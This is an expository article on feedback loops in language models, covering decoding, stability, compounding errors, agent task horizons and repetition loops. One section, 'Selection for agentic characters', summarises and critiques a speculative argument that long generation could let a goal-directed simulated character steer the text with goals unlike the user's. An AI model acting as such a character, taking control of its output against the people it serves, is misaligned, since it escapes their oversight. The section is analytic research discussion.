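# Feedback loops in language models and whether they become unstable

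## Where feedback occurs in a language model, and what instability means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. To generate text, a program picks one piece, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so each run's output becomes part of the next run's input. This is a feedback loop in the engineering sense, like the one formed by a microphone and the loudspeaker it feeds. Feedback loops can howl, oscillate or lock up, and one worry is that the loop in a language model must eventually do the same. Newer designs have added further loops, and the loops do not all behave alike. The word "unstable" also has at least four different meanings, some of which are mutually exclusive.

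### From scores to a chosen token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Inside the network a token starts out as an embedding, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers whose values come from training. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, carries one such vector per token position through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step as

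x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)),

where ℓ counts the layers and f is the update, which differs from layer to layer. One part of f is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions; the other is a small network that works on each position separately. The running sum x is the residual stream. From its value at the last position, after the last layer, the model computes one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

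The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of only four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding is deterministic because it always picks the most likely token, here "all", and the text it produces tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. A real vocabulary holds thousands of odd tokens, and although each is very improbable, together they are drawn often enough to produce strange sentences.

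Temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, is the usual adjustment between the two. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At 10 the four probabilities lie between 0.23 and 0.27, and at 100 they are almost equal. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and draws from the set. With p = 0.9 the example keeps "all", "the" and "your" (together 0.92) and drops "that". Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show the intended effect on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", and top-p sampling with "known for its stunning architecture". These are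 teaching illustrations, and an unrestricted sample from a good model is usually less absurd.

### The four loops

Ordinary generation is the token loop. Its state is the whole context, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far. Farid points out that the context gets longer at every step, so the process never returns to an earlier state, and any statement that a text is repeating itself is about its most recent tokens. The loop exists only at generation time. During training, the network predicts each next token from the true preceding text, regardless of its own earlier predictions. This practice, known as teacher forcing, does not expose the network to its own mistakes.

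Choosing one token discards most of what the network computed. "All" enters the context in the same form whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.95. A soft-token loop keeps that information by returning a weighted average of embeddings, here 0.44 times the embedding of "all" plus 0.33 times that of "the", and so on. Several recent reasoning methods do something similar. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies a simplified version in which a constant prompt is followed by a single vector that each step replaces. The loop is then a smooth map from one vector to the next, which mathematicians have a century of tools for analyzing. Jones stresses that this system differs from ordinary generation, though as the temperature goes to zero it becomes greedy decoding with the same one-token window, unless two tokens tie for the highest probability.

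A looped model has its feedback inside the network, before any token comes out. It applies the same block of layers several times over. The design of Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, one of several that exist, first encodes the prompt as e, starts from a random state s(0), and then repeats

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)),

where R is the shared block. After the last pass a few closing layers turn the state into next-token probabilities. The model has only eight distinct layers, but 32 passes through the four in the middle give it an effective depth of 132. Supplying e again at every pass is input injection.

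A transformer can repeat its layers without carrying a memory along the text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) classifies recurrent transformers by whether they repeat over depth, input steps or both, and argues that looping over depth alone cannot keep track of a changing situation indefinitely. Each update still has to sit in a deeper layer than the one before, so the model eventually runs out of layers, however many passes it makes.

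The text loop is the coarsest. A program gives a finished output, such as a paraphrase or a draft answer, to the same model or another one as new input. Each round includes a complete run of the token loop.

| Loop | What returns as input | State | Does the context grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token loop | The chosen token | Discrete | Yes, by one token per step |
| Soft-token loop | The probability-weighted average of token embeddings | Continuous | Not in the map that Jones studies; yes in practical reasoning methods |
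| Looped model | The hidden state that the repeated block has just produced | Continuous | Not during the passes, which all happen before the next token |
| Text loop | A whole finished text | Discrete | Depends on whether each text replaces the last one or joins it |

In all four loops, the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Training new models on generated text is another kind of feedback, but it changes the weights from round to round, and findings about it do not apply to these loops.

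### Feedback as an iterated map

One formula covers every row of the table:

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state after t rounds, and F is the update made in each round. In the token loop, x is the context, and F runs the network and appends a token. Sampling makes F random, so the same state can lead to many different next states. Greedy decoding removes this randomness. In a looped model, the encoded prompt is the same on every pass and counts as part of F.

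Most of what can happen to a single number under feedback already shows up in the map

h(t+1) = a h(t) + 1, starting from h = 0.

The first three values of h are 1, 1 + a and 1 + a + a². After t steps, h equals (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), or t when a = 1. After fifty steps, h is about 9.95 with a = 0.9, 50 with a = 1, and about 1,164 with a = 1.1. With a = 0.9, h approaches a limit of 10, while with a = 1.1 it grows more than a hundredfold over the next fifty steps.

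A fixed point is a state that F maps to itself. F has a fixed point at 10 when a = 0.9, none when a = 1, and one at −10 when a = 1.1. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by a, so a trajectory that starts at zero approaches the fixed point when a = 0.9 and moves away from it when a = 1.1. Stability therefore requires that nearby states move toward the fixed point, not just that one exists.

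A loop can lose all trace of its starting state and still depend on its input if the input is added again at every step. The constant 1 in the formula plays this role, as input injection does in a looped model. With a = 0.9, only about half a percent of any difference in the starting value remains after fifty steps, so the loop would lose a prompt that entered only through the starting value. The constant, however, determines the limit: if it is c instead of 1, h settles at 10c.

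A cycle of period k is a sequence of k states that repeats as F is applied again and again. Setting a = −1 in the example gives a cycle of period two, in which h alternates between 0 and 1. An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a larger set that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. The cycle 0, 1 is not an attractor, because a trajectory that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 and never gets closer to the cycle.

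When the state is a vector, the Jacobian replaces a. It is the matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in the state to the resulting change one step later. The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and a fixed point attracts nearby states if the spectral radius of the Jacobian there is below 1. This condition only describes the long-run behavior of nearby states. States that start far away may end up elsewhere, and even nearby ones may first move away. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5, but applying it once to the vector (0, 1) makes the vector about ten times longer, and its length falls below the original only at the eighth step. A looped model that runs for only a few passes could therefore stop while a small change is still larger than it was at the start.

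The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, so a gap of size δ becomes roughly δ·exp(λt) after t steps. It describes a whole trajectory, whereas the spectral radius describes a single point. In the scalar example, λ is the natural logarithm of |a|, which is about −0.105 for a = 0.9, zero for a = 1 and 0.095 for a = 1.1. At an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, grows to size one in about 370 steps. Farid cautions that only a finite-time version of the exponent makes sense for a stack of layers, because the stack runs for a small, fixed number of steps.

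These derivatives exist only where the state is continuous, and tokens are discrete. To test the stability of the token loop or the text loop, one has to swap a whole token, or disturb the numbers inside the network, and then see how far the resulting texts diverge.

### What "unstable" can mean

In engineering, instability first suggests a quantity that grows without bound, as h does for a = 1.1. A language model has less room for such growth than the analogy with a howling loudspeaker suggests. In the token loop, the probabilities always sum to one and the chosen token always comes from the same finite list; only the context must grow. In the soft-token loop, Jones shows that the state enters a bounded region after one step and stays there, because an average of embeddings cannot lie outside the region enclosed by the embeddings. The feedback rule alone gives no such guarantee for looped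 models. Their hidden states could grow from pass to pass, and the design of Geiping and colleagues rescales the state at the end of each pass.

A second meaning of instability is collapse into repetition, which in dynamical terms is nearly the opposite of the first. In one of Farid's runs, GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3 settled into repeating a 19-token passage. Under greedy decoding, such a loop is a periodic orbit of the recent tokens, though the full context keeps growing. If the loop is also an attractor, a small disturbance dies away and the text returns to the same passage. A reader would call this text broken, but a control engineer would call the loop stable, and that stability makes it hard to get rid of.

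Instability can also mean sensitivity to small changes, which a positive Lyapunov exponent indicates. In the scalar example, sensitivity and unbounded growth occur together, but in general neither implies the other. With a = 1, h grows without bound, but two trajectories that start 0.001 apart stay exactly 0.001 apart. The logistic map u(t+1) = 4u(t)(1 − u(t)) shows the reverse case. It never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, but starting values of 0.200 and 0.201 become 0.402 and 0.129 after eight steps, so the gap grows more than 250-fold. Bounded motion that never repeats and is sensitive in this way is called chaos.

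Jones found both chaotic and periodic behaviour in the soft-token loop of a single small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. He ran the same loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which should alter nothing beyond rounding errors. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. All 384 loops stayed bounded, which clearly shows that a loop can be bounded and still be sensitive to rounding errors. Reproducible loops were not necessarily producing useful text either, since most were stuck repeating themselves, including one that produced just "is it" repeatedly. This is one author's preprint about an artificial one-vector window, so the counts are weak evidence of how often ordinary generation behaves this way.

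The last meaning, drift away from the task, is not defined in terms of F. A text can be fluent, varied and reproducible but no longer serve its purpose. Mozer and colleagues give an example from Gemini 3 (Fast), a Google model, in a game where the user guesses a number between 1 and 100 and the model replies only "higher" or "lower". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. Nothing blew up or repeated, and the researchers attribute the failure to poor tracking of the state of the game, which is a limit of the architecture rather than a runaway loop. Conversely, two samples from a sensitive model can diverge at the third word and both reach the right answer. A text can drift or stay on task whether the Lyapunov exponent is positive or negative, so drift can only be judged against the task.

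## The argument that repeated steps must go wrong, and the replies

The best-known argument against the token loop is that its output drifts away from correct answers, and the argument uses no mathematics beyond multiplication. Its main proponent is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years. Similar arguments are based on the difference between human and generated text, the characters that a model writes about, or how carefully programs have to sample tokens. Because their premises differ, a reply that refutes LeCun's argument may not refute the others.

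### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun's premises are:

1. Each generated token has some probability e of taking the text out of the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same at every position, and errors at different positions are independent.
3. A text that has left the set never returns to it.

A text of n tokens is therefore still correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this is 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 at 10,000. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that the drift is exponential.

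The argument does not need the assumption that errors are independent, which critics often attack. Let e(t) be the probability that token t is an error, given that everything before it is correct. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then exactly the product of the factors 1 − e(t), however strongly the tokens depend on one another. If e(t) never drops below some fixed e, that product is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. A successful reply therefore has to show either that e(t) falls as the text goes on or that texts can recover from errors. If the reply relies on e(t) falling, it has to fall fast enough. When e(t) shrinks as c/t, the product still goes to zero, roughly as n to the power −c, but when e(t) shrinks as c/t², the product levels off above zero.

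Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the average risk of error per token falls as a text gets longer. They divide a text of n tokens into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and n − k others, whose error rate they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. If the other tokens are harmless and each key token fails with probability 0.01, a text with 100 key tokens is correct with probability 0.37. If k stopped growing at 100, that probability would stay the same however long the text became. But in the measurement they rely on, about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended on distant context, and if k remained 9 percent of n, the probability would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together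 on one benchmark.

The more damaging reply is that a model can recover from its errors. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats a lack of recovery as the main structural weakness of token-by-token generation, arguing that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, so the error may spread through the rest of the reasoning. But a model can correct an error without deleting it. It can write that 17 × 6 is 112, then write that this should be 102, and continue from the right number. If later tokens can correct earlier ones, the probability of being wrong can go down as well as up. As Arbuzov and colleagues note, the writer Gwern raised this kind of self-correction on the forum LessWrong in 2023 as evidence against LeCun's argument.

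A model with two states shows how much this matters. Suppose that a correct text goes wrong at each token with probability e, and that a wrong text becomes correct again with probability r. If c(t) is the probability of being correct after t tokens, then

c(t+1) = (1 − e) c(t) + r (1 − c(t)).

This has the same form as the map h(t+1) = a h(t) + 1, with a = 1 − e − r and r in place of the constant 1. Its fixed point is r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, a is 0.949 and c settles at 0.98. The long-run value depends heavily on r. With e unchanged, it is 0.5 for r = 0.001 and 0.09 for r = 0.0001. LeCun's formula is the special case r = 0, where the fixed point is zero.

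The 0.98 is the chance that the text is on track at a given moment. The chance that it has never gone off track is still (1 − e)ⁿ, which matters more for tasks where some errors can't be undone, such as when an agent deletes the wrong database. If one error in a hundred is unrecoverable, the rate of such errors is 0.00001 per token, and the chance of having avoided them all falls exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but with a half-life of about 69,000 tokens instead of 693. The argument therefore depends on how often models make errors they cannot repair, which the formula does not specify.

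Miranda (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on Stanford's computer science site. He proposes to settle the matter by measuring success rates at different lengths and testing whether the geometric curve or the one with recovery fits them better. His proposal is for systems with a hard checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, that accepts or rejects each step. He reports no results yet. A checker brings in information from outside the model, so a good fit to the recovery curve would show only that the model and checker together recover from errors, not that the model can do so alone.

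Lex Fridman, the interviewer, put a version of the recovery objection to LeCun: since true statements are common in the training data, they might pull a text back toward the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80 percent of what people ask, but that the remaining questions form a long tail too large to cover, and that an unusual prompt can make the model produce nonsense. This is a reasonable worry about unfamiliar prompts, but it is little evidence about the value of r on familiar ones. LeCun's preferred design also contains a loop. It would improve an internal representation of the answer in repeated small steps, each reducing a score for how badly the answer fits the prompt, and only then turn it into text. He evidently accepts repeated steps as long as something pulls each one toward a good answer.

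### The evidence from long tasks

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can test the argument indirectly. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line), times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50 percent success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

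Such growth does not by itself refute LeCun's formula. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from his assumptions and calculate that a model with probability p of getting each step right can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate of s. For s = 0.5, an accuracy of 99 percent per step gives 69 steps, and 99.9 percent gives 693. The formula therefore implies that long tasks are hard, but also that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete.

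The way success rates fall as tasks get longer is more informative than the growth of the time horizon. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's data, meaning a fixed risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On this model, an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80 percent horizon should also be about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, which is close given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

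He has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task. With T for the 50 percent horizon, the success rate at length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ),

where κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ below 1 a falling one. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the finding in February 2026 and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6. The formula gives the following success rates for three workers who all have a 50 percent horizon of one hour:

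| Hazard during the task | 7.5-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Falling, as for agents (κ = 0.6) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| Falling faster, as for humans (κ = 0.37) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

Recovery would make the hazard fall, but so could differences in difficulty between tasks, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are easier per minute than others, the successes at long durations come mostly from the easy tasks, and the average hazard falls even if no agent ever corrects anything. Hamilton adds that METR's longer tasks also tend to be more difficult, so one cannot separate length from difficulty in the data. It is also not clear that the Weibull curve is the right one. METR's own logistic curve fitted better for seven of the fourteen language models he compared, and the Weibull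 curve fitted better for the other seven. The two curves differ mainly at the extremes. In Ord's comparison, the 99 percent horizon is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve. On all of these curves, the success rate still goes to zero for long enough tasks.

As of May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR also skips some releases. In the 2025 paper, 80 percent horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50 percent horizons, and agents did much worse on "messier", less structured work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates.

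These horizons are measured in hours of human work, not tokens, and they describe a larger system than the token loop alone, because agents can run their code and see what happens. They still rule out the pessimistic values of e that usually illustrate LeCun's argument. With e = 0.001 and no recovery, an agent that generates 100,000 tokens on a task would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of success. To succeed half the time, it could make at most about one unrecoverable error per 144,000 tokens. A defender of the formula can choose a smaller e, but then the formula no longer shows that long outputs are out of reach.

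### Continuing text that no human wrote

A defender of LeCun can also accept that models correct some errors, but argue that distribution shift still makes them fail. A network that learned to continue human text has to continue its own text, which is slightly different. Networks are less accurate on inputs unlike their training data, and a less accurate continuation makes the next input even less like that data. On this argument, generated text moves ever further from anything the network can handle.

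Part of this argument is mathematically correct. Let d be the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence per token from human text, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A text of n tokens sampled from the model is then typically about exp(dn) times as probable under the model as under the distribution of human text. With d = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens. Long generated texts are therefore easy to distinguish from human ones, at least for someone who knows both distributions. But the ratio also grows exponentially with length for two novelists with slightly different habits, and both still write coherently. Showing that generated text gets worse as it gets longer therefore requires further evidence.

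The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain it is, and in human text the uncertainty per word stays roughly constant throughout. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman et al., 2019) showed that entropy drifts upward as GPT-2 and an older kind of network generate text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on models of up to 72 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose over the course of the generated texts, while the models' average loss on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly.

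Larger models were hardly better on prose. A typical scaling exponent for prose is −0.10, which means that reducing the miscalibration tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may explain this. In their simplified model, the generator derails once it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of derailing falls with the number m of training tokens as m^(1/α − 1). They measured α = 1.5 for code, so a thousand times more data cuts the chance tenfold. For prose, α is close to 1, so more data barely changes the chance.

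These results are for base models, which are trained only to predict text, under unrestricted sampling. Top-p sampling and low temperature reduce entropy, but they also reduce variety. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, does the same, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Too much entropy is associated with incoherent text and too little with repetition, so a deployed model may not err in the direction the argument predicts. Cao and colleagues also prove that an accurate predictor of the entropy of future text would make it possible to calibrate entropy without losing variety. The procedure is impractical, but it still picks one token at a time, so picking tokens this way does not inherently cause this kind of drift.

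Entropy is only a proxy for quality, so Sinha and colleagues tested the shift on a task with right answers. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and on every turn the model had to add a given word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, and larger models were no less affected. LeCun's assumption of a constant e is therefore too optimistic for these models, because mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely.

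Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. They also managed far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek's thinking model R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. One plausible reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text during training and is rewarded for text that leads to correct answers. Unlike teacher forcing, this exposes the model to its own mistakes. The experiment does not isolate that cause, and keeping a running total is much simpler than most real work. But the experiment does show that sensitivity to past errors varies with how developers train and use a model, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that applies to all token loops alike.

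### Selection for agentic characters

*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, takes distribution shift in a more alarming direction. To predict what people write, a capable model has to represent what they might think and want, including people who do not exist. The post's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At each step the model represents many possible characters, or parts of characters, and some are slightly more goal-directed and more aware of their situation than others.
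2. These have some influence on the next token, and they are better at steering it so that later characters resemble them.
3. Generation repeats the process many times, and training does not penalize it.

A single coherent agent would then control the text, and its goals might not resemble those of the helpful scientists in the prompt. The post compares the situation to a room where a microphone picks up one spoken word, the word is added to the text, and a new set of worlds grows from the longer text. A person in the room who understood this and wanted influence would stand close to the microphone to make their own word more likely to be picked up.

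The author is not confident in these intuitions and is unsure how realistic the threat is, though some researchers had called the dynamic plausible or likely. The author concedes in a footnote that models may be unable to simulate anyone much smarter than a human, or that the characters may fluctuate in ability and never gain enough control. The post reports no experiment. The closest it comes to evidence is an example in which Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, got two fictional characters to realize that a language model was generating their world. Because Janus steered the model toward that outcome, the example doesn't show whether it would happen without steering.

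The post itself makes an exception for an ideal predictor, one that weighs every world consistent with the text so far. Let b(w) be its belief in world w, and P(a|w) the probability that this world produces token a next. The predictor gives a the probability P(a), the sum of b(w)P(a|w) over all worlds. By Bayes' rule, once a appears, the belief in w becomes b(w)P(a|w)/P(a). If the program samples a with exactly the stated probability P(a), the average of the new belief over all tokens is

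Σₐ P(a) · b(w)P(a|w)/P(a) = b(w) Σₐ P(a|w) = b(w).

Generation therefore leaves the expected belief unchanged. In an invented example, worlds W1 and W2 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. W1 produces token A with probability 0.9 and W2 does so with probability 0.2; otherwise they produce token B. The total probability of A is then 0.62. If A appears, the belief in W1 rises to 0.87, and if B appears, it falls to 0.16. Weighted by the chance of each token, these average 0.6. Single runs still settle on one world if the process continues, with the belief in W1 approaching 1 in about 60 percent of runs and the belief in W2 approaching 1 in the rest. These shares match the starting probabilities, so there is no net selection for either world. A character who starts with a probability of 0.001 has at most a 0.2 percent chance of ever reaching 0.5, because a belief with a constant average has at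 most a b/c chance of rising from b to c.

Greedy decoding upsets this balance. If the program always chooses A, the belief in W1 rises from 0.6 to 0.87 and then to 0.97 in every run. Low temperature and top-p sampling have a similar but milder effect. But the bias favors worlds whose tokens are easy to predict, and a single-minded schemer need not be more predictable than a dull character. Sampling that favors likely tokens may therefore explain some of the pull toward repetition without supporting selection for agency.

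The post's argument depends on real models falling short of the ideal. Limited networks rely on shortcuts, which introduce small systematic errors that re-enter the context and add up. In the comments, the author describes a model that mentions green objects slightly too often. Once the text contains many of them, the model might make green rarer to restore the usual frequency, or it might treat the excess as a sign that the writer likes green and produce even more. So a bias at every step is not enough for a takeover. For example, the map h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1 adds 1 at every step and still levels off at 10. Selection for agency requires both errors that favor agency and a loop that amplifies them. The post gives intuitive reasons to expect both, but no measurements of either.

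One commenter found the idea plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people would deliberately run such a model as an agent long before anyone did so by accident. Another objected that a model with fixed weights and a limited context cannot learn from its mistakes and will keep making basic errors. The author replied that context windows may grow and that a simulated agent could keep notes. The author also argued that training would not remove the effect because of teacher forcing, though without using that term. Reinforcement learning has weakened this argument, but whether it discourages or encourages agentic characters depends on which behavior is rewarded.

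### Sensitivity to sampling as a warning about wider loops

Another argument is that looped models and soft-token loops should be harder to keep coherent than ordinary language models, because they feed back a whole vector instead of one token. Ordinary models already stay coherent only if programs choose their tokens with some care, even though a token is a very narrow channel for feedback. This argument is a reconstruction from points that people usually make separately, not the published position of any one author.

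A token does carry far less information than a vector can. One token from a vocabulary of 151,936 carries at most log₂(151,936) ≈ 17.2 bits, and usually much less. The draw among "all", "the", "your" and "that", for example, carries about 1.75 bits on average. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits.

Choosing a token also removes small errors, which is the best point in the argument's favor. In the same example, the logits of "all" and "the" are 0.3 apart. Under greedy decoding, an internal error that shifts each of them by less than 0.15 cannot make "the" overtake "all", so the next step receives the same text as it would have without the error. Digital telephone lines suppress noise the same way, by restoring each pulse to its exact value. A loop that returns continuous vectors has no such step, so an error survives unless the update shrinks it. Shrinking errors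 can be harder in a wider network. If the entries of an n × n Jacobian are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, its spectral radius is about 0.05√n, which is 0.5 for n = 100 but 1.6 for n = 1,000.

However, trained networks are not random matrices, and designers can scale the weights down as the network gets wider. A thousand separate copies of the map h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1 are exactly as stable as one copy, while the logistic map can be chaotic with a single number as its state. Stability depends on whether the update amplifies what is fed back, not on how many bits are fed back per step. Choosing a token can also amplify an error, because a rounding error can decide between two nearly tied logits and so give the next step a different token.

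The inference from sampling to wider loops has another weakness. If Cao and colleagues are right about rare tokens, programs have to sample carefully because an occasional random draw produces a token the network never learned to handle, but a looped model makes no random draws between passes. It also runs those passes during training, so the training loss penalizes errors that build up from one pass to the next. Teacher forcing gives the token loop no such correction. The penalty applies directly only to the numbers of passes used in training.

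## Why generated text falls into repetition at low temperature

Lowering the temperature keeps a model away from the rare tokens that can derail a text, but the text starts repeating a sentence or a line of reasoning, often until it reaches the length limit. Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this repetition in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

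### How a sentence reinforces itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it a passage about a lunar crater and decoded greedily. From the second sentence on, every sentence the model generated was "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands."

A repetition loop forms token by token. Suppose a model generates a sentence beginning "The South Crater" because each token is the most likely at its position. If the next sentence also starts with "The", attention can retrieve what followed "The" last time, which raises the probability of "South". Once "South" is in the context, the match with the earlier sentence is one token longer, which raises the probability of "Crater". When the second sentence ends, the context holds two copies, so the third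 starts with more evidence for copying than the second did. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the copied token every time, as long as it is even slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Xu and colleagues fed the model sentences repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. The average probability rose as copies accumulated, then levelled off. This self-reinforcement occurred even in sequences of random tokens, but it was stronger in ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability, so its output is especially prone to the effect. In the Wikipedia text, only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before.

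Those copies were artificial, but *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) found the same effect when GPT-2 XL generated text freely. Under greedy decoding, 38 percent of all four-token sequences were repeats that had a higher average probability than the previous time they occurred. Under top-p sampling, the figure was 2 percent.

### What the training data contributes

Copying an earlier phrase is often the right prediction for human text. An article about a crater repeats the crater's name, so a good model should assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared. To test how much repetition in the training data matters, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of two-word sequences that were repeats, split each dataset into six parts of equal size, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part.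 The models trained on more repetitive text also generated more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

The parts may have differed in other ways, so Li and colleagues also randomly hid repeated phrases from attention during training. This made the output much less repetitive, which is better evidence that repetition in the training data was a cause. Instruction tuning reduced repetition only if the tuning data contained little of it. In greedy output from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 48 percent of two-word sequences were repeats. Tuning on a standard instruction set reduced this to 15 percent, but tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text raised it to 54 percent.

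The simplest repetition loop consists of one token. *Defying Transformers*, a 2025 blog post, searched for tokens that a model predicts again when given only that token. It calls them fixed points because greedy decoding then repeats the token forever. The proof relies on most current models encoding position by rotating the vectors that attention compares but not the vectors it averages. If every input token is the same, attention averages identical vectors, so its weights make no difference and the output is the same at every position. A model that predicts a token after one copy of it therefore predicts it after any number of copies.

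All ten models that the post tested had such tokens, before and after instruction tuning. Qwen3-8B had 802 before tuning and 20 after, and OLMo 2 13B had 95 and 36. The base version of Gemma 3 1B had 217,240, most of its vocabulary. One of the OLMo tokens was "blah", which appears ten times in a row at 66,000 places in that model's training data. But the proof assumes that nothing precedes the repeated token, not even the start marker that many models expect, and the post did not test whether ordinary text ever leads to these tokens. Some of them were the most likely next token with a probability close to zero, so random sampling would pick a different token at once. The tokens do show that a loop can exist without self-reinforcement, because in this setting the probability of another copy never changes.

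### Looping in reasoning models

Instruction tuning and larger models made repetition less common for a while, but it came back with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

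| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
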